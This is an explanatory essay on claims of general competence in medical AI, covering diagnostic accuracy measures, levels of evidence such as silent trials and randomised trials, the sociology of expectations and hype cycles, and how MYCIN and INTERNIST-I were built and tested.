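# Claims of general competence in medical AI and what happened in use, from the 1970s to 2026

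## What a claim of general competence says, and what counts as a result in use

Medical artificial intelligence is the use of computer programs for work that otherwise requires a clinician's judgement, such as diagnosing a disease, reading a scan, predicting whether a patient will get worse, or choosing a treatment. Kulikowski (2019), in *Beginnings of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM)*, traces the field to the early 1970s, when groups at Stanford, Rutgers, Pittsburgh and around Boston began writing down what specialists knew in a form a computer could reason from. The resulting programs, called expert systems, used hand-written rules or disease profiles. Later programs learned from large collections of labelled images and patient records. Since about 2022, much of the attention has gone to large language models, which learn mainly from text and can read and write it.

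Since the 1970s, people have described medical AI systems as competent on cases beyond those used to test them. Such a statement is a *generality claim*. It can be true, since every test covers only a sample of cases, and newly qualified doctors also treat patients who were not in their exams. But buyers, regulators and patients need to know how far a claim goes beyond the cases tested, because the gap can be small or very large.

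### Three kinds of breadth

*Breadth of problems* means more diseases and tasks. In the 1970s the MYCIN program gave advice on drugs for infections, whereas INTERNIST-I covered, in Kulikowski's description, all of internal medicine. *Breadth of settings* means more hospitals and more kinds of patient. An example is the statement in *Digital psychiatry* (2025) that the flexibility of "generalist medical AI" allows such models to "stay robust in new settings". *Breadth of role* means more of a clinician's job. William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts, thought it likely in 1970 that computers would mainly support doctors' thinking but would sometimes go as far as "largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician", in a paper that Kulikowski quotes. (This was a forecast about computing in general, with no particular system behind it, and Schwartz went straight on to the social costs.)

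A claim can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in the others. For example, a program that read one kind of eye photograph at every clinic in the world would cover a wide range of settings but very few problems.

Each kind of breadth also requires different evidence. Builders can test breadth of problems by adding cases from more diseases. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MedHELM, which scores language models on 121 clinical tasks, from decision support to administration. Testing breadth of settings requires *external validation*, which means testing a system on patients from places or times that were not used to build it. Testing breadth of role requires *deployment*, the use of a system in the care of real patients, because a stored case leaves out much of the job, such as deciding what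 to ask and noticing that the record is wrong. Problems arise when people treat evidence for one kind of breadth as evidence for another, such as when they take a high mark on an examination that samples many diseases as a reason to think that a program could do a doctor's work.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Most tests of a diagnostic program or an alarm compare its answers with a *reference standard*, the best available account of who really had the condition. Every patient falls into one of four groups: true positives (ill and flagged), false negatives (ill but missed), true negatives (well and not flagged) and false positives (well but flagged). Three ratios are calculated from the sizes of these groups.

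- Sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives). This is the share of ill patients whom the program flags.
- Specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives). This is the share of well patients whom it leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value = true positives / (true positives + false positives). This is the share of the program's alarms that are correct.

A doctor who has just received an alarm cares mostly about the positive predictive value, and that number depends on how common the condition is. If *p* is the share of patients who have it, then

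positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, half of whom are ill, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of the patients are ill, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 8% are correct. Developers often test on collections of cases in which disease is common. A system can therefore keep its published sensitivity and specificity in an ordinary clinic, where disease is rarer, and still raise alarms that are nearly all false.

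Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, misleads when a condition is rare. McKinney and colleagues point out that if 5% of notes record a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate and misses every case. Many studies therefore report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC describes only how well the program ranks patients, so someone still has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off.

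### The ladder of evidence

These ratios can come from different kinds of study, and a sensitivity of 90% on stored images is a different finding from 90% on a working ward. The studies can be arranged in seven levels: case tests, comparisons with clinicians on stored cases, silent running on live data (where clinicians don't see the output), studies of clinicians using the system, randomised trials with process measures, randomised trials with patient outcomes, and records of routine use. Other authors use fewer levels or different names. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) calls this literature "conceptually diffuse".

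A *case test* is an evaluation on written cases or stored images that does not affect any patient's care. The standard early example for language models is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Case tests are cheap and repeatable, and they can show that a program has the relevant knowledge or can recognise a pattern. A program that fails one is unlikely to do well with patients, but a pass is weaker evidence that it will. McKinney and colleagues warn that a language model's training data may already include published case reports, and that real cases are often ambiguous, while test cases tend to be textbook examples. A case file can also reveal the answer. For example, a record used to test the detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may include the antibiotics that doctors gave because they already suspected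 it.

A program's score of 80% on a set of stored cases means little until one knows how clinicians score on the same cases. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,046 head-to-head comparisons from studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. The language models beat the humans in 33% of them, and the result depended strongly on the realism of the task and the level of training. Such comparisons leave out the rest of a clinician's work, including examining the patient. They can also lack an independent answer key, and without one there is no way to tell who was wrong when the program and the human disagree. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025), which covers 36 commercial products for reading eye images, found that 22% of the studies behind them compared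 the product with humans and used no other reference standard.

In *silent running*, the system processes patients' data as it comes in, but the treating clinicians do not see the output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a failure they found this way at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model was built to predict, from ultrasound images, which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a fifth of the original data, held back for testing, the model reached an AUC of 0.90, with 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity. On new patients between August and December 2020, the AUC was 0.50, with 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, which means that the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

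The hospital and the disease were the same as before. The team first noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main problem was the file format. The original images were jpegs and the new ones were pngs, and once the team saved the new images as jpegs, the AUC rose to 0.85. After the team retrained the model on both sets of patients, its AUC was 0.91 in a second silent round, with 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity.

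The positive predictive value would not have revealed the failure, because it was nearly the same for the working model and the useless one. When a program flags everyone, this value equals the share of cases that are positive, here 136 of 523 kidneys, or 26%. The original sensitivity and specificity imply about 28% in the training data, where obstruction was much rarer.

Silent running also shows whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether the number of alarms is bearable, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes. It cannot show what clinicians would do with the output, because they don't see it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a month-long pilot in which 28 physicians at a Brussels university hospital were given a language-model assistant within the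 records system. Of the 28, 64% used it daily, mostly to summarise records, find information and draft notes. Such a pilot can show that busy physicians will use an assistant and can reveal practical faults, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether anyone's care changed. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on clinicians working with language models as generally "preliminary yet highly uncertain and context-dependent".

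A randomised trial uses chance to decide which patients, clinicians or hospitals get the system, then compares them with those that don't. A difference between the groups larger than luck would produce can therefore be attributed to the system. Some trials use a *process measure*, which describes how care was given, such as the quality of notes or the number of lesions found. Others measure a *patient outcome*, such as recovery, admission to hospital or death.

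Process measures are the most common main result in trials of medical AI. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials published between 2018 and late 2023 in which an AI system influenced patients' care. In 46 of them, the main measure was diagnostic yield or performance. Seventy of the 86 reported a favourable main result, but 54 were single-centre trials and 37 came from gastroenterology, where nearly all tested whether software that analyses the endoscopy video helps the doctor find more abnormalities. Han and colleagues also think some unfavourable trials were probably never published.

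A good process result makes a benefit to patients more plausible but does not establish it. Finding more growths in the bowel is worthwhile if the extra ones would have done harm. A system's output can also fail to change treatment. In one of the trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, a system identified patients with an irregular heartbeat who were at high risk of stroke, but prescriptions of blood thinners to prevent strokes did not rise. Some measures fall between process results and benefits to patients, such as the time a patient's blood sugar stays within its target range.

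Trials that measure patient outcomes test what a patient would want to know. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues wrote the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline for trials of AI in 2020, citing a growing recognition that these systems must be shown to affect health outcomes. Such trials are hard to run because deaths and admissions are rare in most clinics, so a trial needs a great many patients, and because much besides the software affects these outcomes. McKinney and colleagues describe a choice between measures that researchers can trace to the system and measures that matter more clinically. The two kinds of measure can give different results within a single trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports better notes and treatment plans in Kenyan primary care but no significant change in treatment failure. A null result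 also has to be read with the size of the trial in mind, because a small trial can miss a real but modest benefit.

Evidence from routine use comes last because it is furthest from the laboratory. It is weaker proof of cause than a randomised trial because it usually has no control group, but it can show whether clinicians keep using a system after the researchers leave, what rare harms occur, and how performance shifts as patients and equipment change. Computer reading of electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, has a long record of routine use. In much of the world, according to Shortliffe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a computer now writes the report and a cardiologist checks and approves it.

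Systems do not have to pass through the stages of evidence in order. Han and colleagues report that only a few of the nearly 300 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared had gone through a randomised trial. The 36 eye-image products were all on sale, but seven had no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy, and only 38% of the studies on the rest were independent of the manufacturer.

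### Four periods of claims

The table gives the usual case for each period. Exceptions exist in every row, and the later periods overlap.

| Period | Typical claim | Highest rung usually reached |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, 1970s to mid-1980s | A specialist's advice from a computer, in one field or across internal medicine | Case test, with clinicians for comparison in the best-known instances |
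| Commercial diagnostic programs, mid-1980s to 1990s | Diagnostic help across internal medicine, for any doctor with a small computer | Case test; few studies of routine use |
| Image reading and risk prediction, 2010s onward | Expert-level performance on one task, at any hospital | Tests on stored images and records, often against clinicians; randomised trials with process measures in a few specialties |
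| Foundation models, 2021 onward | Almost any medical task, in almost any setting | Case test; randomised trials still few |

Kulikowski writes that most expert systems ended up as teaching tools because clinicians had little time to sit at a computer and the stored knowledge was costly to keep current. INTERNIST-I eventually became QMR, a reference program for small computers. By 1991, researchers were asking why so few studies looked at systems in routine use, and why the systems were so hard to move from one site to another. Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN, collected these questions and tried to answer them. By then, funding had slumped after a burst of publicity.

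Image-reading systems addressed a narrower range of problems than earlier systems had. According to *Medical AI and AI for Medical Sciences* (2024), more than 500 cleared diagnostic devices covered only a few tasks between them. Yet claims about the software's role grew until radiologists were debating whether it would replace them.

Foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and then used for many tasks, brought back claims to handle a wide range of problems, on a larger scale than before. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* (2024) describes them as having "potentially limitless applications", and *Digital psychiatry* writes of a "nearly unlimited range of medical tasks". But of the 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine that Chen and colleagues counted, 1,704 used examination-style tasks and 1,857 used simulated scenarios. The other 1,048 used real patients'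 data, and 19 of those were randomised trials. The count stops in September 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. It also measures what researchers have tested rather than how well the systems work. A system tested only on cases may be excellent in use, but nobody yet has the evidence to tell.

Comparing a promise from the 1970s with one from the 2020s requires a fixed procedure, because hindsight could otherwise bias the choice of evidence. The first step is to record the claim's date and its maker's original wording, before any later retreat or embellishment. The second is to find the test that supported the claim on that date and place it on the ladder. The third is to find the most informative later study of use, whether favourable or not. Choosing the most informative study means that a silent failure like the one in Toronto does not count permanently against a model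 that its builders later repaired. The study must also cover the same system as the claim, which can be hard to check, since only 35 of the 131 studies of eye-image products reported which software version they had tested.

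## How expectations shape a technology before it works

A claim that a medical program is generally competent can change what people do long before anyone has tested the program. Investors may fund the company, and a hospital may stop hiring for a post that it thinks software will soon fill. The *sociology of expectations* studies these effects. In this literature, an *expectation* is a public statement about a technology's future that other people act on in the present, such as a company's sales forecast.

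The sociology of expectations took shape in Europe in the 1990s. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) credits Arie Rip, among the first researchers there to study funding agencies, and his doctoral student Harro van Lente. *Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993) examined the worldwide race to build high-definition television, among other cases, and argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) compared early hopes in biotechnology with how people later remembered them. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial that van Lente co-wrote, drew this work together.

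Brown and Michael describe the approach as looking at the future rather than into it. For the prediction that software will replace radiologists, this would mean recording who makes it, what they need from their listeners, and what the listeners then do, rather than trying to work out whether it will come true.

### Performative expectations

Borup and colleagues treat expectations as *performative*, a term from the philosophy of language for utterances that do something as well as describe something. A person who says "I promise", for example, makes a promise by saying it. Expectations about a technology take longer to have an effect and depend on other people acting on them. Nerlich (2017) explains that when people portray a future in a certain way, others start to take steps, such as investing, that help bring that future about.

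Brown and Michael's main case was xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and cells into people. In the early 1990s, new genetic techniques seemed about to stop the human immune system from rejecting animal tissue, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Treating the brain with animal cells was a less well-known possibility than transplanting whole organs. A government regulator later told Brown and Michael that the field's official committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone had been thinking about whole organs. The expectation of whole-organ transplants had therefore influenced which experts sat on the committee, although such transplants had still not arrived when Brown and Michael wrote.

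A performative expectation does not have to come true. The promise of pig organs moved money and appointments without producing the transplants on time. In the same way, a hospital board that believes a vendor's statement that a program works everywhere may skip a local test, but its belief does nothing for the program's accuracy on the hospital's own scans. (Belief can improve software by a slower route, since investors' money pays for data and engineers.)

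### From promise to requirement

Van Lente's *promise-requirement cycle* describes how a hope becomes an obligation. It starts with a promise too general to check, such as that AI will relieve a shortage of radiologists. If enough people find the promise credible, it attracts attention and money. Sponsors then have to decide what they are paying for, so they set targets, such as a program that finds a given share of lung tumours on chest scans within three years. Developers now have to deliver what they had offered as a possibility. Until the deadline, they have what researchers in this field call a protected space, in which they can try things and fail without having to show a finished product.

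When the deadline comes, the sponsors compare the results with the targets. Good results make the next promise more credible. If the results are poor, the developers may abandon the promise, ask for more time, or narrow its scope (for example, from all chest disease to tumours). Audétat notes that the results can differ greatly from the original promise, as long as they are convincing enough to win another round of funding. The cycle then starts again from the revised promise.

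AI as a whole has a similar history. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how early researchers set out to build machines that think like people and exaggerated what was possible in the short term. Their sponsors had little interest in artificial brains and wanted industrial or military uses. Over the decades, the field narrowed towards practical applications. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK, who said that hype could harm their research because people came to expect or fear more than the specialists could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds.

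The cycle depends on someone comparing results with promises, but often nobody does. Audétat points to technologies that keep their funding without ever producing the promised breakthrough, as if developers could put off delivering it indefinitely. Other projects deliver results but lose their funding because they don't attract venture capital or because they threaten somebody's business.

A promise can survive poor results partly because its wording is vague. *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2024) argues that promises about AI are unusually hard to test because "AI" is such a loose term, and because the people making them rarely specify which technical steps will lead to the goal. According to *Democracy versus innovation* (Pesch, 2019), promoters also explain failures away by blaming too little money, too much legislation or a society that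 wasn't ready. Any of these explanations may be true in a given case, but the original promise goes unexamined. A new name can also help innovators evade earlier criticism and start another round of promotion. In *Will the bubble burst?*, Michalec (2025) reports returning to the same criticisms for "smart cities", "connected cities" and "digital twins", which represented similar ideas about sensors and mapping software.

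Claims of general competence are easy to protect because a sponsor can't test "competent across medicine" directly. Sponsors and developers are likely to settle on something they can measure, such as a score on a licensing exam. If the program gets that score, the developers have met the requirement, and the larger promise becomes more credible too.

### The certainty trough

How much people believe a technology's promise seems to depend partly on their distance from the laboratory. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance from where the knowledge is produced, a pattern known as the *certainty trough*. Uncertainty is high among the people who run the tests, because they have seen how much can go wrong in producing a result. It is lower among people who are committed to the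 technology and use the results without producing them. It rises again among those further away who oppose the whole programme or support a rival one.

Brown and Michael add that one person can occupy two places on this graph. A scientist who is doubtful in the laboratory may sound certain when raising money, because there the scientist is using results rather than producing them. Entrepreneurs who make a promise benefit immediately if their company's shares rise, whereas investors, patients and public bodies are usually the ones harmed if the promise later fails.

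The trough predicts that developers of medical AI will have doubts that their customers never hear. The Toronto team, for example, knew from silent running how easily a model with a good AUC can fail. A manager choosing a product for a hospital sees the AUC, a demonstration and perhaps a list of other customers. That manager will probably be more confident than the engineers when buying, and less confident after some months of use, once the faults have appeared. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, to buyers in roughly this position. A buyer who wants a frank estimate would do better to ask the people who ran the tests, preferably when no sale depends on the answer.

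Members of the public fall at different points on the graph. Patients who hope for a treatment can be as certain about it as any buyer. Brown and Michael's regulator recalled that kidney patients' associations pushed hard for xenotransplantation until they learned about the obstacles. People who think that software threatens their work, or who object to machines in care, belong at the far end of the graph. Their doubts may have little to do with accuracy, so a better test result may not change their minds.

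There is a little evidence for the pattern in medical AI. For *Beyond the hype*, De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people who worked on or with AI and robots in health and social care: 18 scientists, 4 clinicians, and 8 people from technology companies and non-profit care. Nearly two thirds were people they classed as elite scientists, with long publication records, who were slightly more pessimistic about the technology than the others. That fits the near side of the trough. But the group was small, the researchers recruited them partly through one another, and there were no patients or carers, so the interviews can't be used to trace the rest of the curve.

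### The hype cycle

The best-known picture of how expectations change over time is the *hype cycle*, a chart published since 1995 by Gartner, a company that sells research and advice on information technology. Expectations rise steeply after a triggering event to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb gently to a plateau of productive use. (This trough is a period of time, unrelated to MacKenzie's.) Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, study firms like Gartner that specialise in producing and selling knowledge about the future. Audétat remarks that Gartner takes part in the market for promises that its charts describe. A customer who sees a product charted just past the peak may decide to wait, and so contribute to the fall.

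The curve in Gartner's hype cycle chart always has the same shape, and analysts judge where on it each technology belongs. Readers can easily mistake it for a plot of data. The vertical axis has no units, and technologies move along the curve at different speeds. The usual justification is that the curve adds enthusiasm, which rises and falls quickly, to technical maturity, which grows slowly and then levels off. The sum can have a peak, a dip and a plateau. This is a reasonable explanation of how such a shape could arise, but it doesn't establish how often it does.

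Some technologies did go from early promise to disappointment. Everyone in Brown and Michael's study remembered xenotransplantation that way, and the bold promises of gene therapy collapsed around 2000. Trust in AI and funding for it slumped twice, in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, in periods specialists call "AI winters".

Systematic searches have found less support for Gartner's hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in the company's reports. They concluded that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's curve. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that the patterns varied widely.

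Galanos objects to the idea of AI winters for two reasons. First, AI is a collection of applications that kept developing while trust and funding were low. Second, the metaphor implies that another winter is due. Galanos also argues that hype tends to move from one social group to another instead of fading. If enthusiasm had only passed from journalists to civil servants, someone counting newspaper articles would wrongly conclude that it had collapsed.

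A second difficulty is that expectations exist at several levels. Ruef and Markard (2010) distinguished hopes for a particular project, which can change quickly, from hopes for a whole field, which last longer, and from beliefs about a technology's place in society, which last longest. One medical product can therefore fail without changing the general belief that AI will transform medicine. Whether an observer sees a trough depends on which level they measure.

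Hindsight makes the curve look more regular than it was. Suppose that someone counts the newspaper articles about a technology in each of several years. No later year can exceed the highest one, because it is the highest. No year after the lowest of those later years can be lower still. The record will therefore show a rise, a peak, a trough and a recovery unless the highest year happens to come first or last, or the lowest year after it comes at the very end. If the counts differ from year to year and fall in a purely random order over *n* years, the chance of finding the full pattern is

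(*n* − 2 − *H*) / *n*, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 2).

This comes to about 53% for ten years and 73% for twenty. Real press coverage isn't random, and a dramatic peak is stronger evidence of a hype cycle than a slight one. Still, anyone who can choose the peak and the trough afterwards will find a hype cycle in many records that have none.

People also tend to revise their memory of what they expected to fit how things turned out, and technologies that never recover are less likely to come to mind as examples. Brown and Michael also find the idea that optimism gives way to disappointment circular, because people take high expectations as a sign that a technology is young and then observe that expectations of young technologies are high.

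A hospital that sees enthusiasm for a product falling can't tell from the curve whether the product will recover or disappear. It would learn more from external validation or a trial.

### Modest promises and frightening ones

Modest promises can also win support, though most of this work concerns grand ones. *Sociology of Low Expectations* (Gardner, Samuel and Williams, 2015) examines a clinical team that offered deep brain stimulation, a treatment delivered through implanted electrodes, to children and young people with movement disorders. Publicity around such treatments was optimistic, but the clinicians gave patients and families a more modest and uncertain account of what the treatment might do for each child. Gardner and colleagues argue that these lower expectations also kept the project going, because families and clinicians then agreed on how to judge whether the treatment had worked.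 However, a team that defines success in advance can choose too low a standard.

De Togni and colleagues interviewed health professionals who work on AI. Some preferred terms such as "intelligence amplification", which suggest software that helps clinicians rather than replacing them. A senior professor and clinician regarded "AI" as more or less a marketing term, and expected the useful parts to be absorbed into ordinary tools once the excitement had passed. A scientist who had spent a whole career studying robots for social care said the money should go on paying human carers more. A data scientist blamed hype for a "tremendous amount of poorly designed systems" in diagnosis.

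According to De Togni and colleagues, these same people contributed to the hype and recognised that it brought in investment. Staying ambiguous about what AI could do helped them justify their work and shielded it from criticism. A sceptical remark in an interview is therefore weak evidence that the speaker's grant applications are equally sceptical.

Frightening predictions can spread much as hopeful ones do. Audétat argues that a promise's popularity affects whether sponsors feel they have to act on it, and that concern as well as enthusiasm can make a promise popular. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave a lecture predicting pregnancy outside the body and the genetic modification of people. Aldous Huxley mocked these promises in his 1932 novel *Brave New World*, and in Audétat's view the satire made the lecture famous. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* described a war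 fought with atomic bombs. By Audétat's account, the physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1933, and it encouraged him to continue working and to warn that others had to build such a bomb before the Nazis did.

Audétat chose these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how often fear has such effects. But they suggest why a warning can strengthen belief in the technology it warns about. The prediction that software will replace radiologists threatens radiologists and appeals to their employers, and both reactions assume that the software works. A medical student who avoids radiology because of the prediction is acting on it, as an investor would. Fear can also direct funding, including funding for safety research.

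### Can the theory be wrong?

A sceptic may object that this account fits any outcome. Promises that attracted the necessary resources can explain a technology's success, and inflated promises can explain its failure. Audétat's exceptions strengthen the objection, because finance or popularity then explains why a technology keeps its funding without results or loses it despite good ones. A theory that fits every combination of promise and result doesn't help predict which technologies will work.

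Its defenders can accept that last point, because the theory is about how people behave around a technology. Its claims about that behavior could be shown to be false if, for example, developers proved more certain than buyers, or if the size of a promise had nothing to do with how its makers get their money.

Ulrike Felt tested something close to the second of these in a 1993 study, which Audétat describes. She compared how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductivity, a field of physics in which an IBM laboratory in Zurich made a major advance in 1986. American coverage was full of technological dreams and competition with Japan. Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers paid more attention to technical detail and speculated far less about applications. The physics was the same everywhere, so it can't explain the difference. American universities knew that they needed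 broad public support for their funding, whereas physicists in the other three countries saw no such need.

This comparison of four countries is decent evidence that the way science is funded affects what scientists promise, though the countries differ in many other respects. It doesn't show how much the promises then affected the technology. Nobody can rerun the history of superconductors without the publicity, so the nearest substitute would be to compare similar projects promoted with different promises, using statements recorded before the results came in. Much of the literature relies instead on single cases and on interviews held afterwards, which are good for learning how a promise influenced people but not for measuring how much it mattered.

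People also use failed promises as arguments about new ones. Brown and Michael asked their interviewees whether stem cells, then the newest hope for replacing damaged organs, would disappoint as xenotransplantation had. A kidney surgeon thought they would not, because putting a pig's kidney into a human goes against basic biology and using stem cells does not. A researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, which had started much of the interest in cloning, expected stem cells to run into the "same brick walls". Brown and Michael regard both answers as performative, because the surgeon's helps to build support for stem cells and the researcher's helps to hold it back. Similarly, sceptics can cite past disappointments in medical AI against funding a new system, and vendors can reply that the technology has changed. The vendors may well be right, but only tests of the new system can establish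 that.

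## The first broad diagnostic programs and how they were tested

Many early projects in AI and medical computing reported success through anecdotes about cases that a program had handled well. *The Problem of Evaluation*, an account by MYCIN's builders of how they tested it, describes the criticism this drew. The MYCIN and INTERNIST-I teams both later published tests that compared their programs with clinicians on a set of cases. MYCIN was much narrower than INTERNIST-I, covering blood infections and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain.

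### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN's builders proposed in their first grant application, in 1973, to give doctors "consultative advice regarding an appropriate choice of antimicrobial therapy" (reproduced in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*). Choosing a therapy is harder than looking up a drug, because treatment for a severe infection often has to start before the laboratory has identified the organism. The doctor has to cover the likely and the dangerous organisms without giving more drugs than necessary.

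MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules. It had 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives several in English. Under Rule 37, if an unidentified organism is rod-shaped, grows in air and is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria.

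MYCIN applied its rules by *backward chaining*, working from a question back to the facts that would answer it. To identify an organism, the program looked for every rule whose "then" part concerned the organism's identity. Each condition in the "if" part of those rules became a new question, which the program tried to answer with other rules in the same way. If no rule could answer it, the program asked the doctor. This kept the questions relevant, and the doctor could see which rule had prompted each one. A consultation still took around 50 or 60 questions.

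The 0.8 in rule 37 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Often several rules support the same conclusion. If two of them have positive certainty factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them as

*a* + *b* − *ab*.

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore give 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. The rule with 0.6 leaves a doubt of 0.4, and the rule with 0.5 removes half of that doubt. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total cannot exceed 1.

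The formula treats each rule as a separate piece of evidence. Ten rules with a factor of 0.3 each combine to give 0.97, even if all ten rely on nearly the same observation. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another account from the project, acknowledges that the combined factor quickly approaches 1 even when the individual rules are weak. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them.

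In practice this had a limited effect on treatment. In 1979 two members of the project, William Clancey and Greg Cooper, rounded all the certainty factors to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended drugs did not change in any. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. The content of the rules evidently mattered more than the exact numbers. The task also left more room for error than naming a single disease would have, because one drug can kill many different organisms.

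### The blinded test of 1979

MYCIN's builders tested it on blood infections twice before they designed a convincing study. In Shortliffe's first study, five infection specialists at Stanford reviewed its advice on 15 cases. The second study used ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford. Approval was about 75% both times. The builders had hoped for 90% before letting doctors use the program, but they did not know whether human specialists could reach that figure. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

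*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know how the program worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records, making sure to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The people were five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a junior doctor and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received served as the tenth set of prescriptions.

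Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, one from each specialist for each of the ten cases.

The evaluators accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and an average of 55.5% of those from the five faculty specialists, whose individual scores ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. They accepted 57.5% of the treatments patients had actually received and 30% of the student's prescriptions. MYCIN covered every treatable organism, while the student failed to do so three times and two of the specialists once each. The hospital's own doctors covered them all too, but often by prescribing several drugs where one or none would have been enough.

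These results are good evidence that MYCIN could prescribe for written cases of meningitis about as well as specialists. The evidence that it was better is weak, because it received only two more acceptable ratings than the highest-scoring specialist (52 against 50). The study found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but the ten included a student who did much worse than everyone else.

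MYCIN's score of 65% looks less poor given how often the evaluators disagreed with each other. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes a later analysis of the same data by the graduate student Reed Letsinger, who found that two evaluators disagreed about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. Letsinger also scored the evaluators' own choices by their colleagues' ratings, and half of the evaluators did better than MYCIN. The evaluators may have had an advantage, however, because they could look at the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

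MYCIN's builders therefore used expert opinion as the reference standard. They counted the program's advice as correct if the experts agreed with it, even if both turned out to be wrong. Some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong one, so the outcomes of ten cases would have been weak evidence of whether the advice was good. But this kind of test cannot detect a mistake that the whole specialty makes.

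Yu and colleagues made a narrow claim, writing that MYCIN's ability to select drugs for meningitis "compares favorably" with that of Stanford's specialists. They suggested that it could help doctors with little experience of particular infections, but left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost, and how it would affect patients. They also said that the data demonstrated the program's reliability. Ten cases are limited evidence for that, although they also mentioned informal testing on several hundred more. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, their retrospective, MYCIN's builders wrote that they had intended to test it on hospital wards but never did.

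The MYCIN project's one broader claim was that its way of reasoning could work in many fields if specialists supplied new rules for each. The builders showed this by removing the medical rules from MYCIN and using the remaining program, which they called EMYCIN, to build advisers in several other areas of medicine and in electronics, tax and software. This did not make MYCIN itself competent in any of those fields, and the builders described EMYCIN's generality as "strongly bounded". EMYCIN suited problems in which a program weighs a fixed set of facts against a preset list of possible answers.

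### INTERNIST-I's scores

INTERNIST-I came from the University of Pittsburgh, where the computer scientist Harry Pople worked with Jack Myers, a prominent physician who wanted to put some of his diagnostic skill into a program. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) observe in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that nobody had successfully widened a program built for a limited field. The Pittsburgh team therefore started with the whole of internal medicine. By 1982 they had put 15 person-years into profiles of more than 500 diseases, using about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and test results.

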